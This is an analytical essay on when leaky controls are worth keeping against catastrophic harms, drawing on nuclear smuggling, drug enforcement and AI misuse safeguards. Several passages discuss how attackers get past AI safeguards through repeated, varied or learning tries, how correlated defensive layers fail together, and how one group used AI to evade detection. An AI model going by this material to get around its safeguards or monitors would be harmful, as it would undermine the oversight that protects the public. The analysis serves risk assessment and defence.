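# Is partial interdiction worth it when a single success is catastrophic?

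## What a partial control is and when its leaks matter

Partial interdiction means using a control that stops, slows or deters some attempts at a harmful act but not others. Most controls on smuggling, terrorism and dangerous technology are partial. Customs officers open a small share of the containers that reach a port, banks flag only some suspicious transfers, and AI safeguards block many dangerous requests but not all. People tolerate these leaks with ordinary crime because each burglary the police fail to prevent does limited damage. But a single nuclear explosion in a city, or a single release of a pathogen that goes on to spread, would be a catastrophe.

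Someone in charge of a control against harms of that size faces a hard decision about whether to keep it. The control is known to leak, it costs money or gets in the way of legitimate work, and a single successful attack would be a disaster.

Levi (2006), in *Prepared Statement of Michael A. Levi*, addressed this question for a US Senate subcommittee reviewing efforts to detect smuggled nuclear weapons. Levi argued that a tool "may deserve investment" even if it cannot defeat every plot, so long as it complicates plots, makes them more likely to fail and is part of a broader defence. Whether it does deserve investment depends on how many people try, how often the control stops them, what they do next, and what else the money could buy.

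Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, faced the same problem in 2026, when its staff found scientists using Claude for research that could have helped someone develop a biological weapon. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company could not tell whether the work was legitimate, because the research that leads to vaccines can also help someone engineer a pathogen. It intervened anyway, reasoning that missing a real plot could have severe consequences. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that there were five such cases and that Anthropic banned accounts. The bans held back some useful biology if all the scientists were honest, but that loss may have been worth accepting if even one was not.

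### Attempts, tries and rates

An attempt is one actor's serious effort to carry out the harmful act, and it counts once however many tries it includes. A control's interception rate is the share of attempts it stops. People often quote the share of tries stopped instead, which can make a control look far better than it is. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), sophisticated attackers who get ten tries can still bypass the safeguards on AI models around half the time. If every try had the same independent chance of working, those safeguards would stop about 93 per cent of tries but only 50 per cent of attempts.

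A list of caught cases does not give the interception rate either. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026) finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the misuse it described. But Anthropic could describe only the misuse it had found, so the same report could have come from a company that caught every plotter or only one in ten.

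The annual risk is the number of attempts in a year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. When this number is small, it is close to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. The base rate is the annual risk without the control, and the control's benefit is the base rate minus the annual risk with the control. Over decades, even an imperfect control can make a large difference. Allison (2018), in *Nuclear Terrorism*, calculates that cutting the annual risk of a nuclear terrorist attack from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would raise the chance of fifty years without one from almost zero to 60.5 per cent.

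Nobody knows the true base rate for nuclear terrorism. Levi and Allison once debated it in public, and Lewis notes in *More Nuclear Terrorism* that both thought the exact figure hardly mattered, since even a small chance of catastrophe is worth worrying about. That is a fair reason to take the danger seriously, but the figure does matter when deciding how much to spend, because a control that removes a tenth of the risk is worth a hundred times more if the risk is 1 per cent a year than if it is 0.01 per cent.

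### Four ways a leaky control can work

A control can lower the annual risk by stopping an attempt, raising its cost, delaying it, or deterring the actor from making it.

The clearest way a partial control can help is by stopping an attack. A Pakistani man named Khan planned to enter the United States and carry out a mass shooting at a Jewish centre in Brooklyn. The authorities caught him before he could do so, and the Justice Department has since announced his guilty plea.

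Raising the cost of an act doesn't make it impossible. In mid-1995 the US government clamped down on ephedrine, a key ingredient of methamphetamine. The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* describes a study of California by the economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia, who found that people could still buy the drug, but at three times the previous price and lower purity.

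Delay is harder to see, and it can wear off. Security software has long slowed hackers down by recognising their tools, which forces them to build new ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to watch for detection and rebuild its tools automatically. The software still recognised the tools, but each detection delayed the group much less. Delay can also mean that a capability takes longer to become widely available, which gives defenders time to prepare.

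The clearest example of deterrence comes from late 2002, when Faris, who was working for al-Qaeda, drove across the Brooklyn Bridge to judge whether he could bring it down. He reported that "the weather is too hot", which the Justice Department took to mean that the plot was unlikely to work (PBS 2003). Police patrols and the structure of the bridge had both helped to put him off, so the patrols deserve only part of the credit. Deterrence is usually harder to confirm, since most people who drop a plan never explain why. Faris's reasons are on record only because investigators caught him later.

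### Four fields compared

The value of a partial control depends on the threat, so the same interception rate has a different value against drug trafficking, nuclear smuggling, terrorist financing and AI misuse.

| Field | Number of attempts | Does profit drive them? | Can a failed actor try again? | Is one success enough to do the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trafficking | Thousands of shipments a year | Yes | Yes, and cheaply | No; the harm grows with the quantity delivered |
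| Nuclear smuggling | Around ten known cases a year, few with weapon material | For sellers, yes; for a group that wants a bomb, no | With difficulty, because the material is scarce | Yes, if the load is enough for a weapon and the rest of the plot works |
| Terrorist financing | Many transfers, few of them for a very large attack | Rarely | Usually, through another channel | No; money is one step towards an attack |
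| AI misuse | Very many harmful requests, few known efforts towards mass killing | In fraud and much hacking, yes; in mass killing, no | Yes, often within minutes | In fraud, no; with a weapon of mass killing, yes, if the actor also manages everything after the AI's answer |

The figure for drugs is a rough calculation. Producers made 3,708 tonnes of cocaine in 2023, according to NDTV's *Global Drugs Production At 3,708 Tonnes, 34% Jump From 2022*. The large loads that US agencies seized in fiscal year 1985 averaged 340 kilograms, according to Reuter's *Quantity Illusions and Paradoxes of Drug Interdiction* (1988). At that size, the 2023 output would fill about 11,000 loads, and many real loads are smaller.

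For nuclear material, the best count comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. From 1993 through 2025 it recorded 4,626 incidents in which material was outside regulatory control, of which 359 were probably linked to trafficking or malicious use (*IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material*, Physics Today, 2026). Those 359 average about eleven a year, and they cover all radioactive material, most of it useless for a nuclear bomb. In 2024 there were three such incidents out of 147, and another 21 whose purpose the IAEA (2025) could not determine. Nuclear Engineering International reports that confirmed traffickers are mostly opportunists with small quantities who want money. The counts include only incidents that someone noticed and a government reported, so the real number is higher by an unknown amount.

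Terrorist financing fits the table least well. A money transfer is one part of an attempt and does no harm by itself, so blocking it may end the plot or just send the plotters to another source of funds.

AI misuse includes several different kinds of activity. The cases that Anthropic describes involve suspected state-sponsored groups, ordinary criminals, spyware vendors and politically motivated individuals. A fraudster who loses an account opens another, much as a drug smuggler who loses a shipment sends another. Someone trying to make a weapon that could kill thousands is closer to the nuclear case. The same safeguard may therefore do little against the fraudster but a good deal against the weapon maker, and a single figure for its effectiveness would hide that difference.

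### Why the same seizure rate can be useless or valuable

Cocaine shows how a high seizure rate can achieve very little. *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, Potter's review of Levi's book *On Nuclear Terrorism*, repeats US estimates from 2004 that cocaine leaving South America for the United States had a 35 to 70 per cent chance of arriving. On those figures, smugglers were losing about a third to two thirds of what they sent, yet the trade survived because cocaine is cheap near its source. *On Reuter's Contribution to Drug Policy Debate* (Aziani, 2026) explains that traffickers treat seizures as an expected loss and ship more to make up for it. If half the loads disappear, a smuggler who wants one to arrive sends two. Seizures and supply can therefore rise together. *Cocaine manufacture and seizures*, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, records new highs for both in 2024.

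A group with enough material for one bomb cannot send two. If a control gives it the same even odds, half of such attempts end at the border and the annual risk falls by half. A seizure that would only raise a smuggler's costs ends the group's attempt. The odds may also deter some groups from trying. Potter doubts that a trafficker with a small supply of nuclear material would accept the risks a cocaine smuggler accepts, and adds that several analysts have found terrorist groups cautious about operations, willing to risk their lives but not in futile ones. This is a plausible argument about how such groups think, but it doesn't show how many have given up.

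All of this assumes that an actor who fails once does not try again. Levi guessed in 2006 that someone crossing the southern US border illegally had less than an even chance of getting through on any one try. But US policy at the time was to release many of the people caught, who could then try again, so the chance of eventually getting in was much higher. Levi proposed giving border agents portable radiation detectors, so that they would at least know not to release anyone carrying nuclear material. The detectors would not lead to more people being caught at the crossing, but they would keep those caught with nuclear material from trying again.

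Conversely, a control that works well against a market can fail against plots. Suppose a control stops nine in ten drug shipments and smugglers can't make up the loss. Far fewer people would use the drug. Now suppose a hundred capable groups a year attempt a catastrophe, and each plan will work unless the control stops it. The same control would let about ten through, so at least one catastrophe a year would be almost certain. Leaky controls are therefore worth most against catastrophic attacks when attempts are already rare.

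A market control can do much of its good by raising prices. Tripling the price of methamphetamine, for example, matters to people who buy it every week. A plotter who needs to buy something only once may simply pay, though this depends on the weapon. For nuclear material, Levi thought price was a major barrier to all but the wealthiest terrorist organisations.

An interception rate is also an average over the people who usually come up against the control. Levi complained that planners worried too much about the "Ten-Foot Tall Terrorist", who is resourceful and lucky enough to evade any defence, when many real groups are "Five-Foot Tall". In the same testimony, Levi conceded that states are much better than terrorists at getting past detectors and borders. A control that reliably catches amateurs is worth a lot if amateurs make most of the attempts that could succeed, but little if the danger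 comes from a few experts. The interception rate alone will not show which is true.

### Terms for AI, and the order of work

The same question arises with AI, where people often worry that a model could bring an amateur closer to an expert's ability. A language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to answer questions, write and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. Uplift is how much using an AI model raises an actor's chance of success or shortens the time they need. (Anthropic uses the word more loosely, for how much more harm an actor did with AI than without it.) Refusal training makes a model decline harmful requests. A classifier is a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run without its developer's controls.

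Open-weight models limit what other safeguards can achieve. Their misuse is harder to prevent and trace, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. In late 2025, Bengio put them less than a year behind the leading closed models. Blocking access to a closed model may therefore stop an impatient or unskilled actor but only delay a patient one by some months.

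Deciding whether a leaky control is worth having takes four steps. The first is to calculate how the annual risk changes with the number of attempts, the interception rate, and the chance that a blocked actor tries again or goes elsewhere. The second is to estimate these inputs from controls with a long history, in drug enforcement, nuclear and arms smuggling, and terrorist financing. The third is to apply the same method to AI, replacing the old estimates wherever there is direct evidence about models and the people who misuse them. The last is to compare the reduction in risk with the control's drawbacks, including its effect on the honest users it turns away.

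## How to calculate what a leaky control is worth

Many people reject leaky controls without calculating their value, arguing that a catastrophe only has to happen once. The best-known version of this argument comes from the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland. On 12 October 1984, an IRA bomb exploded in the Brighton hotel where Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher was staying. It killed five people but left Thatcher unhurt. In a statement later reprinted by the republican newspaper An Phoblacht (2016), the IRA said that it had been unlucky that day, but that "we only have to be lucky once", while Thatcher would have to be lucky always.

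A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books has since used the line to explain why prominent figures, including the investor Warren Buffett, call nuclear terrorism "inevitable". In computer security, *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) makes the same point about hackers, who need only one working exploit, while defenders must guard against every threat.

### The objection that only perfect prevention counts

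As an argument against partial controls, the IRA's line has three premises:

1. One success would be a catastrophe.
2. The control leaves some chance of success.
3. A control that leaves any chance of success is not worth having.

A single nuclear bomb or engineered pathogen could cause a catastrophe, and the controls on both leak. A leaky control can still be worth having, because it should be compared with the same danger without the control rather than with complete safety, which isn't available. A patient wouldn't refuse an operation that cut the risk of death from 18 per cent to 8 per cent just because some risk remained.

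Security researchers often apply this all-or-nothing standard without stating it. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that an attack counts as a success if it breaks one version of one model in favourable conditions, while people expect a defence to hold across many models and against attackers who adapt. One successful attack proves that a defence leaks, but it is weak evidence of how often the defence stops real attempts, which someone deciding whether to keep it needs to know.

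Levi, whose testimony on nuclear smuggling defended imperfect tools, reversed the IRA's line. The Wilson Center's *Book Launch*, an account of a talk on his book, describes a nuclear plot as a sequence of stages, from getting the material to moving it and setting off the bomb. The plotters must succeed at every stage, so defenders can stop the plot by blocking any one of them. Small reductions in the chance of success at each stage therefore compound. A plot with five stages, each 90 per cent likely to work, succeeds 59 per cent of the time. If controls cut each stage to 80 per cent, it succeeds 33 per cent of the time.

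Some evidence suggests that long chains of steps hold attackers back in computer security too. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems. Once the defenders had to meet realistic constraints, the two sides performed nearly equally well, partly because attacks with several stages often failed to finish within the 15 minutes allowed. Real attackers usually have more time, and newer models are faster.

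Deciding between the two slogans requires numbers, because the IRA's leaves out how unlikely each success may be, and Levi's leaves out that a group that fails may start again.

### From attempts to annual risk

A first estimate needs three inputs: the number of attempts per year, the chance that each would succeed if the control did not exist, and the control's interception rate. Multiplying the first two gives the base rate. The control removes a share of it equal to the interception rate, which leaves:

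Annual risk = attempts per year × chance of success × (1 − interception rate)

This is an average number of catastrophes per year, so it can be larger than one. To turn it into the chance of at least one catastrophe over a longer period of T years, divide the period into a large number of short slices, m. The chance of a catastrophe in any one slice is the annual risk times T, divided by m. The chance of getting through all the slices safely is one minus that figure, multiplied by itself m times. As the slices get shorter, the result approaches exp(−annual risk × T), where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. Therefore:

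Chance of at least one success in T years = 1 − exp(−annual risk × T)

The formula assumes that the annual risk is constant and that one success does not make another more or less likely. It also assumes that actors the control stops do not switch to another route or wait, so those responses need a separate correction.

An interception rate can also mislead because it averages over strong and weak actors. If a control stops six in ten attempts, but only those by groups too incompetent to succeed anyway, it has not reduced the risk. The formula should use the share of otherwise successful attempts that the control would stop.

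### A worked example

Suppose a threat involves two attempts a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of success. The base rate is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 catastrophes a year, or one every fifty years on average. Over ten years, the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.2), or 18.1 per cent.

A control that stops 60 per cent of attempts cuts the annual risk to 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008, and the chance over ten years to 1 − exp(−0.08), or 7.7 per cent. Even though four in ten attempts still get through, the control lowers the chance of a catastrophe in the next decade by about 10 percentage points. Whether that is worth the money depends on the cost of the control and the size of the catastrophe.

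A leaky control can delay a catastrophe even though any constant risk, however small, makes one almost certain eventually. In the example, the control cuts the chance of a catastrophe within fifty years from 63 per cent to 33 per cent, although over several centuries the chance approaches 100 per cent either way. It also raises the average wait for the first catastrophe from 50 years to 125, and in that time governments may find better ways to reduce the danger.

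In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) made the same kind of calculation with estimates for a real threat. Bunn assumed that two terrorist groups were capable of a nuclear attack and that each had a 30 per cent chance each year of seriously trying to get a weapon or material, which makes 0.6 attempts a year. The groups might use outside thieves, corrupt insiders, the black market or a friendly state. Bunn weighted the chance of success on each route by how often groups would choose it, which gave a 20 per cent chance of getting the material. Bunn then assumed a 40 per cent chance of turning it into a working bomb and a 70 per cent chance of delivering and detonating the bomb. Multiplying these three chances gives a 5.6 per cent chance that an attempt ends in a nuclear attack. At 0.6 attempts a year, the chance of an attack is about 3.4 per cent per year and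 29 per cent over ten years.

Imperfect measures made a large difference to that result. When Bunn halved the chance of getting the material and the chance of building the bomb, the ten-year risk fell from 29 per cent to 8 per cent. In another case, a counterterrorism policy removed a fifth of the groups and cut the remaining groups' chance of success by 40 per cent. Bunn put the ten-year risk under that policy at 9.4 per cent, but the calculation mistakenly applies the 40 per cent cut to 3.4 per cent instead of the 5.6 per cent chance per attempt. The correct figure is about 15 per cent, so the policy would cut the risk by about half, not by two-thirds as Bunn calculated.

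Bunn's inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic. The three to six known attempts to get nuclear weapons or material in the previous fifteen years would suggest a 10 to 20 per cent yearly chance of an attempt by each of two groups. Bunn used 30 per cent to allow for undetected attempts. With the lower figures, the ten-year risk would be roughly 11 to 21 per cent.

Researchers now estimate AI misuse risk from similar parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) multiplies the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. It does this first for actors who use little or no AI, then for actors who do use it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) likewise separates the harm people would do anyway from the harm AI adds, and proposes setting limits on misuse risk according to total expected harm.

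The number of attempts may not stay fixed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied this kind of model to nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated that AI raised the risk in seven. The increase came from all four parts of the model: more actors, more attempts, better odds and more damage. The paper advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers, but because the parts multiply, increases in several of them compound. If AI doubled both the attempts and the chance of success in the invented example, the base rate would rise from 0.02 to 0.08. The 60 per cent control would then leave an annual risk of 0.032, which is higher than the risk before AI with no control. The control would still be preventing four times as much harm as before, though someone watching the risk rise might conclude that it had failed.

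### When there are too many attempts

The objection is right when attempts are so numerous that some will succeed whatever the control does. Keep the 1 per cent chance of success and the 60 per cent interception rate, and change only the number of attempts:

| Attempts per year | Chance of a catastrophe within a year, no control | With a control that stops 60% | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
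| 2 | 2.0% | 0.8% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 18.1% | 7.7% | 10.4 |
| 100 | 63.2% | 33.0% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 95.0% | 69.9% | 25.1 |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 98.2% | 1.8 |

At first the control becomes more valuable as attempts increase, because there is more risk to remove. Its value peaks when the base rate is about 1.5 catastrophes over the period, then falls towards zero. With 1,000 attempts a year, the control still stops 600, but the remaining 400 produce four successes on average. The demand for near-perfect prevention is correct in that situation, because a control would have to stop 99.92 per cent of attempts to bring the risk back down to the level in the first row.

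The length of the period matters as much as the number of attempts per year, because twenty attempts a year for ten years carry the same risk as 200 in a single year. A control can therefore be well worth having for the next five years but barely change the chance of a catastrophe within a century. Someone who only needs to get through a dangerous period, such as the wait for a vaccine, should use the length of that period in the formula.

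Even with very many attempts, the objection depends on what "catastrophe" means. If the first success would end civilisation, a control that cuts the average number of successes from ten a year to four makes little difference. But if each success destroys part of one city, the same control prevents six such losses a year on average. Its value should then be measured by how much it reduces the average number of successes per year, not the chance of at least one.

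A threat with 1,000 attempts a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, would produce a success within weeks. Nobody has seen anything like that with nuclear weapons or engineered pandemics, so their base rates have so far been much lower, though it is harder to infer how low from the lack of successes. Ordinary hacking is closer to the bottom row of the table. Attempts are constant and some always succeed, so companies plan for recovery as well as prevention.

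### When one actor can try many times

Even when few actors make attempts, a control can fail to stop most of them if each can try repeatedly. Suppose a control has a 60 per cent chance of blocking each try, independent of the others, and each actor can make five tries. The chance that it blocks all five is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8 per cent, so about 92 per cent of actors get through. A control that blocks 90 per cent of tries still lets about 41 per cent of actors through.

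If each actor in the base example gets five tries, a control that blocks 60 per cent of tries lowers the ten-year risk only from 18.1 to 16.8 per cent. A control that blocks 90 per cent of tries lowers it to 7.9 per cent, about the same reduction as permanently stopping six in ten actors.

Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that whether attackers need only one success depends on what they lose when they fail. They can repeat a campaign until it works, and they lose little from each failure unless it reveals their methods or equipment. Some attacks also face few barriers. The Heartbleed software flaw was enough for a complete attack because it let outsiders read other people's private information from servers that were open to the public by design.

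Repeated tries are much less of a problem if failing is risky for the actor. Suppose half of all blocked tries lead to an arrest, or to a ban the actor cannot get around. If the control blocks 60 per cent of tries, the share of actors who get through within five tries falls from 92 to 57 per cent. If it blocks 90 per cent, the share falls from 41 to 18 per cent.

Imperfect detection can have a very large effect when an attack needs many tries. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, imagines 100,000 attackers facing 15 defences, each of which takes about 20 tries to break. If every try carries a 5 per cent chance of detection, and detection lets the defender throw the attacker out and repair the damage, the chance that at least one attacker gets through is below 5 per cent. If the chance of detection doubles, the chance that any attacker gets through falls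 to about one in a hundred million. These figures depend heavily on detection ending the attack, so they don't apply to a website where an attacker can open a new account and carry on.

The calculation so far assumes independent tries, but tries against one system seldom are independent, because many are near copies of one another. Lohn notes that computer worms, which spread by repeating one attack, typically all fail or all succeed against a given target, because a defence that holds against the first copy holds against the rest. If an actor's five tries are identical, a 60 per cent block lets 40 per cent of actors through however often they try. Lohn expects AI to make tries more varied, which would bring the share of actors who get through closer to the 92 per cent for independent tries.

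People also differ in skill. A control that blocks 60 per cent of attempts might give every actor a 40 per cent chance on each try, or it might always let 40 per cent of actors through and always stop the rest. Either way, 40 per cent succeed if each actor tries once, but after five tries 92 per cent have succeeded in the first case and 40 per cent in the second. A tester can distinguish the two cases by letting the same people try repeatedly.

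Repeated attempts are more likely to succeed if actors learn from their failures than if each attempt is independent. Suppose a control blocks 90 per cent of first tries, but the block rate falls by ten points after each failure, reaching 50 per cent on the fifth try. Then 85 per cent of actors get through within five tries, compared with 41 per cent if they learned nothing. In an extreme case Lohn describes, each defence holds once and then stays broken, so an attacker facing ten defences needs only twenty tries.

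The safest method is to give testers as many tries as a real actor would have and count how many testers succeed at least once. You can put that result directly into the formula without assuming that the tries are independent.

### When there are several barriers

Repetition helps the defender when an actor has to pass several barriers in one attempt. Suppose one barrier would stop 60 per cent of all actors and another would stop 50 per cent of the same actors. If passing one has no bearing on passing the other, the share who pass both is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 per cent. With both barriers, the ten-year risk in the base example falls to 3.9 per cent.

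But if everyone who can beat the first barrier can also beat the second, 40 per cent still get through and the ten-year risk stays at 7.7 per cent. In the best case, the second barrier stops everyone the first misses. The same two test results are therefore consistent with anywhere from 0 to 40 per cent getting through.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and that failure rates can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025) show how much this condition matters in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safety techniques each fail 10 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten will fail together 10 per cent of the time, as often as one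 technique alone.

Independent defences can also make up for a large number of attackers. In Lohn's simplest model, ten defences that each fail 43 per cent of the time keep the chance of any breach by five attackers at about one in a thousand. By the same formula, 25 such defences would keep the chance that low against a million attackers. But few organisations could find 25 defences with no weakness in common.

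Failures become correlated when barriers depend on the same thing. Two customs checks that both rely on the cargo list will miss the same false entry, and one corrupt official may be able to let a shipment through both. The actor's skill is another common factor. A well-funded state service that can forge a passport can probably also hide a payment, whereas an amateur may be able to do neither. But skill in one task does not always carry over to another. Levi criticised the belief that a group able to steal bomb material would go on to master the engineering.

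The nuclear power industry has long designed its safety layers to be independent, so that a single cause cannot defeat several at once. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes this principle and warns that independence is harder to achieve with AI, which can fail in more varied ways than a reactor and whose chance of failure is harder to assess.

AI systems that check one another are an example of the problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that one AI model writes, another defends and a third tests. If all three come from the same or similar models, the tester tends to miss the same flaws as the writer. The paper also cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so buying the tester from another company may not be enough.

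The value of a second barrier depends on the share it stops of the actors who get past the first. Suppose the first barrier lets 40 per cent of actors through. If the second stops half of all actors but none of those who get past the first, 40 per cent still get through. If it stops only 30 per cent of all actors but also 30 per cent of those who get past the first, 28 per cent get through. Dung and Mai reach a similar conclusion about AI safety research, where they would often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails in the same cases as the rest.

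### What to estimate, and how the estimates go wrong

The benefit of a control is the base rate multiplied by the interception rate. If the interception rate might be anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent, the benefit is uncertain by a factor of three, but the base rate can be far more uncertain than that. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* finds that published estimates of the likelihood of a nuclear terrorist attack differ by up to nine orders of magnitude, a factor of a billion. Testing a control more precisely will not make up for that much uncertainty, so it is better to run the calculation with a low, a middle and a high base rate and see whether the decision changes.

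Security assessments often avoid estimating the number of attempts by setting the probability of an attack to one, as Nelson and Nelson (2011) observe in *Probability of Attempted Armed Theft of Nuclear Weapons*. This does no harm when comparing two defences for the same site, because the unknown number of attempts is the same for both. But it can badly mislead someone dividing a budget between sites, or deciding whether to have the control at all, because it makes a threat that may never arise look as urgent as one that arises every year.

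| Input | What to estimate | Sign of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Serious efforts by actors with some chance of success | The figure is one by default, or it counts every suspicious request or transfer |
| Chance of success without the control | The odds of completing every stage, from preparation to harm | It covers only one stage, or it implies catastrophes that never happened |
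| Interception rate | The share of otherwise successful attempts that the control stops | It comes from a list of caught cases, or from tests with amateurs alone |
| Tries per attempt | How often an actor can try, what each failure costs and what the actor learns | The calculation uses the block rate for a single try |
| Overlap between barriers | The share that each barrier stops among actors who have passed the others | Someone multiplied the failure rates without testing the barriers together |
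| Response to the control | How many actors give up, wait or go elsewhere | Every actor whom the control stops disappears from the calculation |
| Period and trend | The years that matter to the decision, and whether the risk will change during them | One annual figure covers decades in which the technology will change |

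## What drug enforcement shows about raising costs

Drug enforcement has a long record of how people respond to a control that only partly works, and how soon its effects wear off. By the late 2000s the United States was spending about $40 billion a year on drug control, three-quarters of it on enforcement, according to *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010). Police and customs officers can't stop every sale or shipment, so the main case for the spending is that it makes drugs more expensive and harder to find.

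### The risks-and-prices model

The standard version of this argument, called "risks and prices", comes from a 1986 article by Reuter and Mark Kleiman. Enforcement exposes drug sellers to arrest, prison and the loss of their goods. Sellers accept those risks only if the pay is high enough, so they charge more, and at the higher price some people buy less or never start.

Risks to street dealers can add far more to the final price of drugs than risks to smugglers, because each dealer sells small amounts. The typical daily cocaine seller in Washington in 1988 sold about $3,600 worth a month, or $43,200 a year. Suppose this dealer would want $50,000 for each year spent in prison. If tougher policing adds an average of a tenth of a year in prison for every year of dealing, the dealer needs another $5,000 a year and must raise prices by about 12 per cent. A smuggler with a single 340-kilogram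 load could recover the same $5,000 by adding one and a half cents per gram.

Caulkins and Reuter give this breakdown of the retail price of cocaine in 1990:

| Part of the price | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Buying the cocaine in Colombia | 1% |
| Bringing it into the United States | 12% |
| Labour | About 16% |
| Seized drugs and other property | 8–11% |
| Money laundering | 2–4% |
| Packaging, processing and storage | About 2% |
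| Compensation for the risk of prison | 24% |
| Compensation for the risk of violence | 33% |

More than half the price of cocaine was compensation for the risk of prison or violence, as was almost all the cost of importing it. A courier company would carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, while smuggling a kilogram of cocaine into Miami added about $13,500 to its price.

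The last step, from higher prices to lower use, depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in consumption for each 1 per cent rise in price. Almost all serious studies find that drug users respond to price, but the studies disagree about how much. At an elasticity of −0.5, a 10 per cent price rise cuts use by about 5 per cent, so the drug trade takes in more money even though it sells less.

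### Why border seizures add so little

Cocaine is cheap until it crosses the border, so smugglers can replace a lost load at little cost. In Caulkins and Reuter's figures, a kilogram cost less than $1,500 when it left Colombia, about $15,000 in Miami and over $100,000 on the street.

Suppose customs officers seize a third of all shipments. Traffickers have to send 1.5 kilograms for each one that arrives, so a price of $15,000 in Miami covers $10,000 for each kilogram sent. Of that, $1,500 pays for the cocaine and $8,500 for carrying it. Now suppose the officers improve a great deal and seize half. Traffickers have to send two kilograms for each one that arrives, and the Miami price rises to $20,000. That adds $5 a gram to a drug that sells for $100 a gram.

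Smugglers may also want more money because the work is riskier. If they charge 50 per cent more per kilogram sent, the Miami price reaches $28,500 and the street price rises by 13.5 per cent. At an elasticity of −0.5, the higher seizure rate would cut cocaine use by between 2.5 and 7 per cent. For a group with one irreplaceable load, the same increase would cut the chance of getting through from 67 to 50 per cent, reducing the risk from such groups by a quarter.

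This calculation assumes that dealers pass on the extra cost dollar for dollar. They may instead mark up the price by a percentage at each stage, because some of their costs, such as theft by employees, rise with the value of the drugs. Caulkins and Reuter illustrate the difference with heroin that costs $50,000 a kilogram at the border and $500,000 on the street. If the border price rises by half, the street price rises by about 5 per cent if dealers pass on only the extra dollars, and by 50 per cent if they use percentage markups.

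Cocaine prices in the 1980s and early 1990s fitted the second pattern better. But prices were mostly falling then, and something else may have lowered them at every stage. Caulkins and Reuter do not settle the question. If the second pattern is right, the improvement in the cocaine example would raise street prices by at least a third, and seizures would be worth much more than most analysts have assumed.

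### More prisoners, cheaper drugs

If the risks-and-prices model is correct, locking up more dealers should raise prices, and the United States tried this on a very large scale. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a cocaine seller's risk of prison was more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985. Based on the 1990 breakdown, a fivefold increase in compensation for that risk would nearly double the price of cocaine. Instead, the price fell to a quarter of its 1985 level, and heroin also became much cheaper.

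Weaker demand may have helped lower prices, since the number of chronic cocaine and heroin users fell by about a third between 1988 and 2000. But Caulkins and Reuter argue that the puzzle remains after allowing for demand. The trade may also have become more efficient as it grew. Nobody knows what cocaine would have cost without the extra imprisonment, which may have kept prices somewhat higher, but not by enough to offset whatever was pushing them down.

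Pollack and Reuter (2014) reviewed the available studies in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* and reached a similar conclusion. Prohibition itself raises prices far above legal-market levels, but they found little evidence that a higher risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises them further, even at the level of the trade that the police target. There are few studies, and all of them have serious problems. Pollack and Reuter still thought the case for mass imprisonment was weak enough that some wealthy countries should probably spend less on enforcement.

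Modest enforcement may achieve most of what enforcement can. Once a drug is illegal and the police make some effort against it, dealers have to watch for police, keep small stocks and pack by hand instead of using machines. Extra policing may not change their behaviour much more. Caulkins and Reuter suggest that even halving the interdiction budget might make no difference, because traffickers would still take the same expensive precautions. If other controls work the same way, studies of strengthening a control are a poor basis for predicting the effects of abolishing it.

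Both reviews also suggest that enforcement may work best before a drug has a mass market, while buyers and sellers still have trouble finding each other. Few of the many new drugs that appear each decade become popular. Early enforcement may be the reason, or most of them may have failed anyway. Researchers can't easily tell which, because a market that never formed leaves almost nothing to study.

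### Controlling an ingredient instead of the drug

Controlling an ingredient can reduce a drug's supply more than seizing the finished drug if traffickers have few sources for the ingredient. Methamphetamine producers rely on ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold medicines. Making these chemicals takes a complex industrial process, so production is concentrated, as Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) explain in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* A government that restricts sales by a few large suppliers can therefore affect many illegal laboratories at once.

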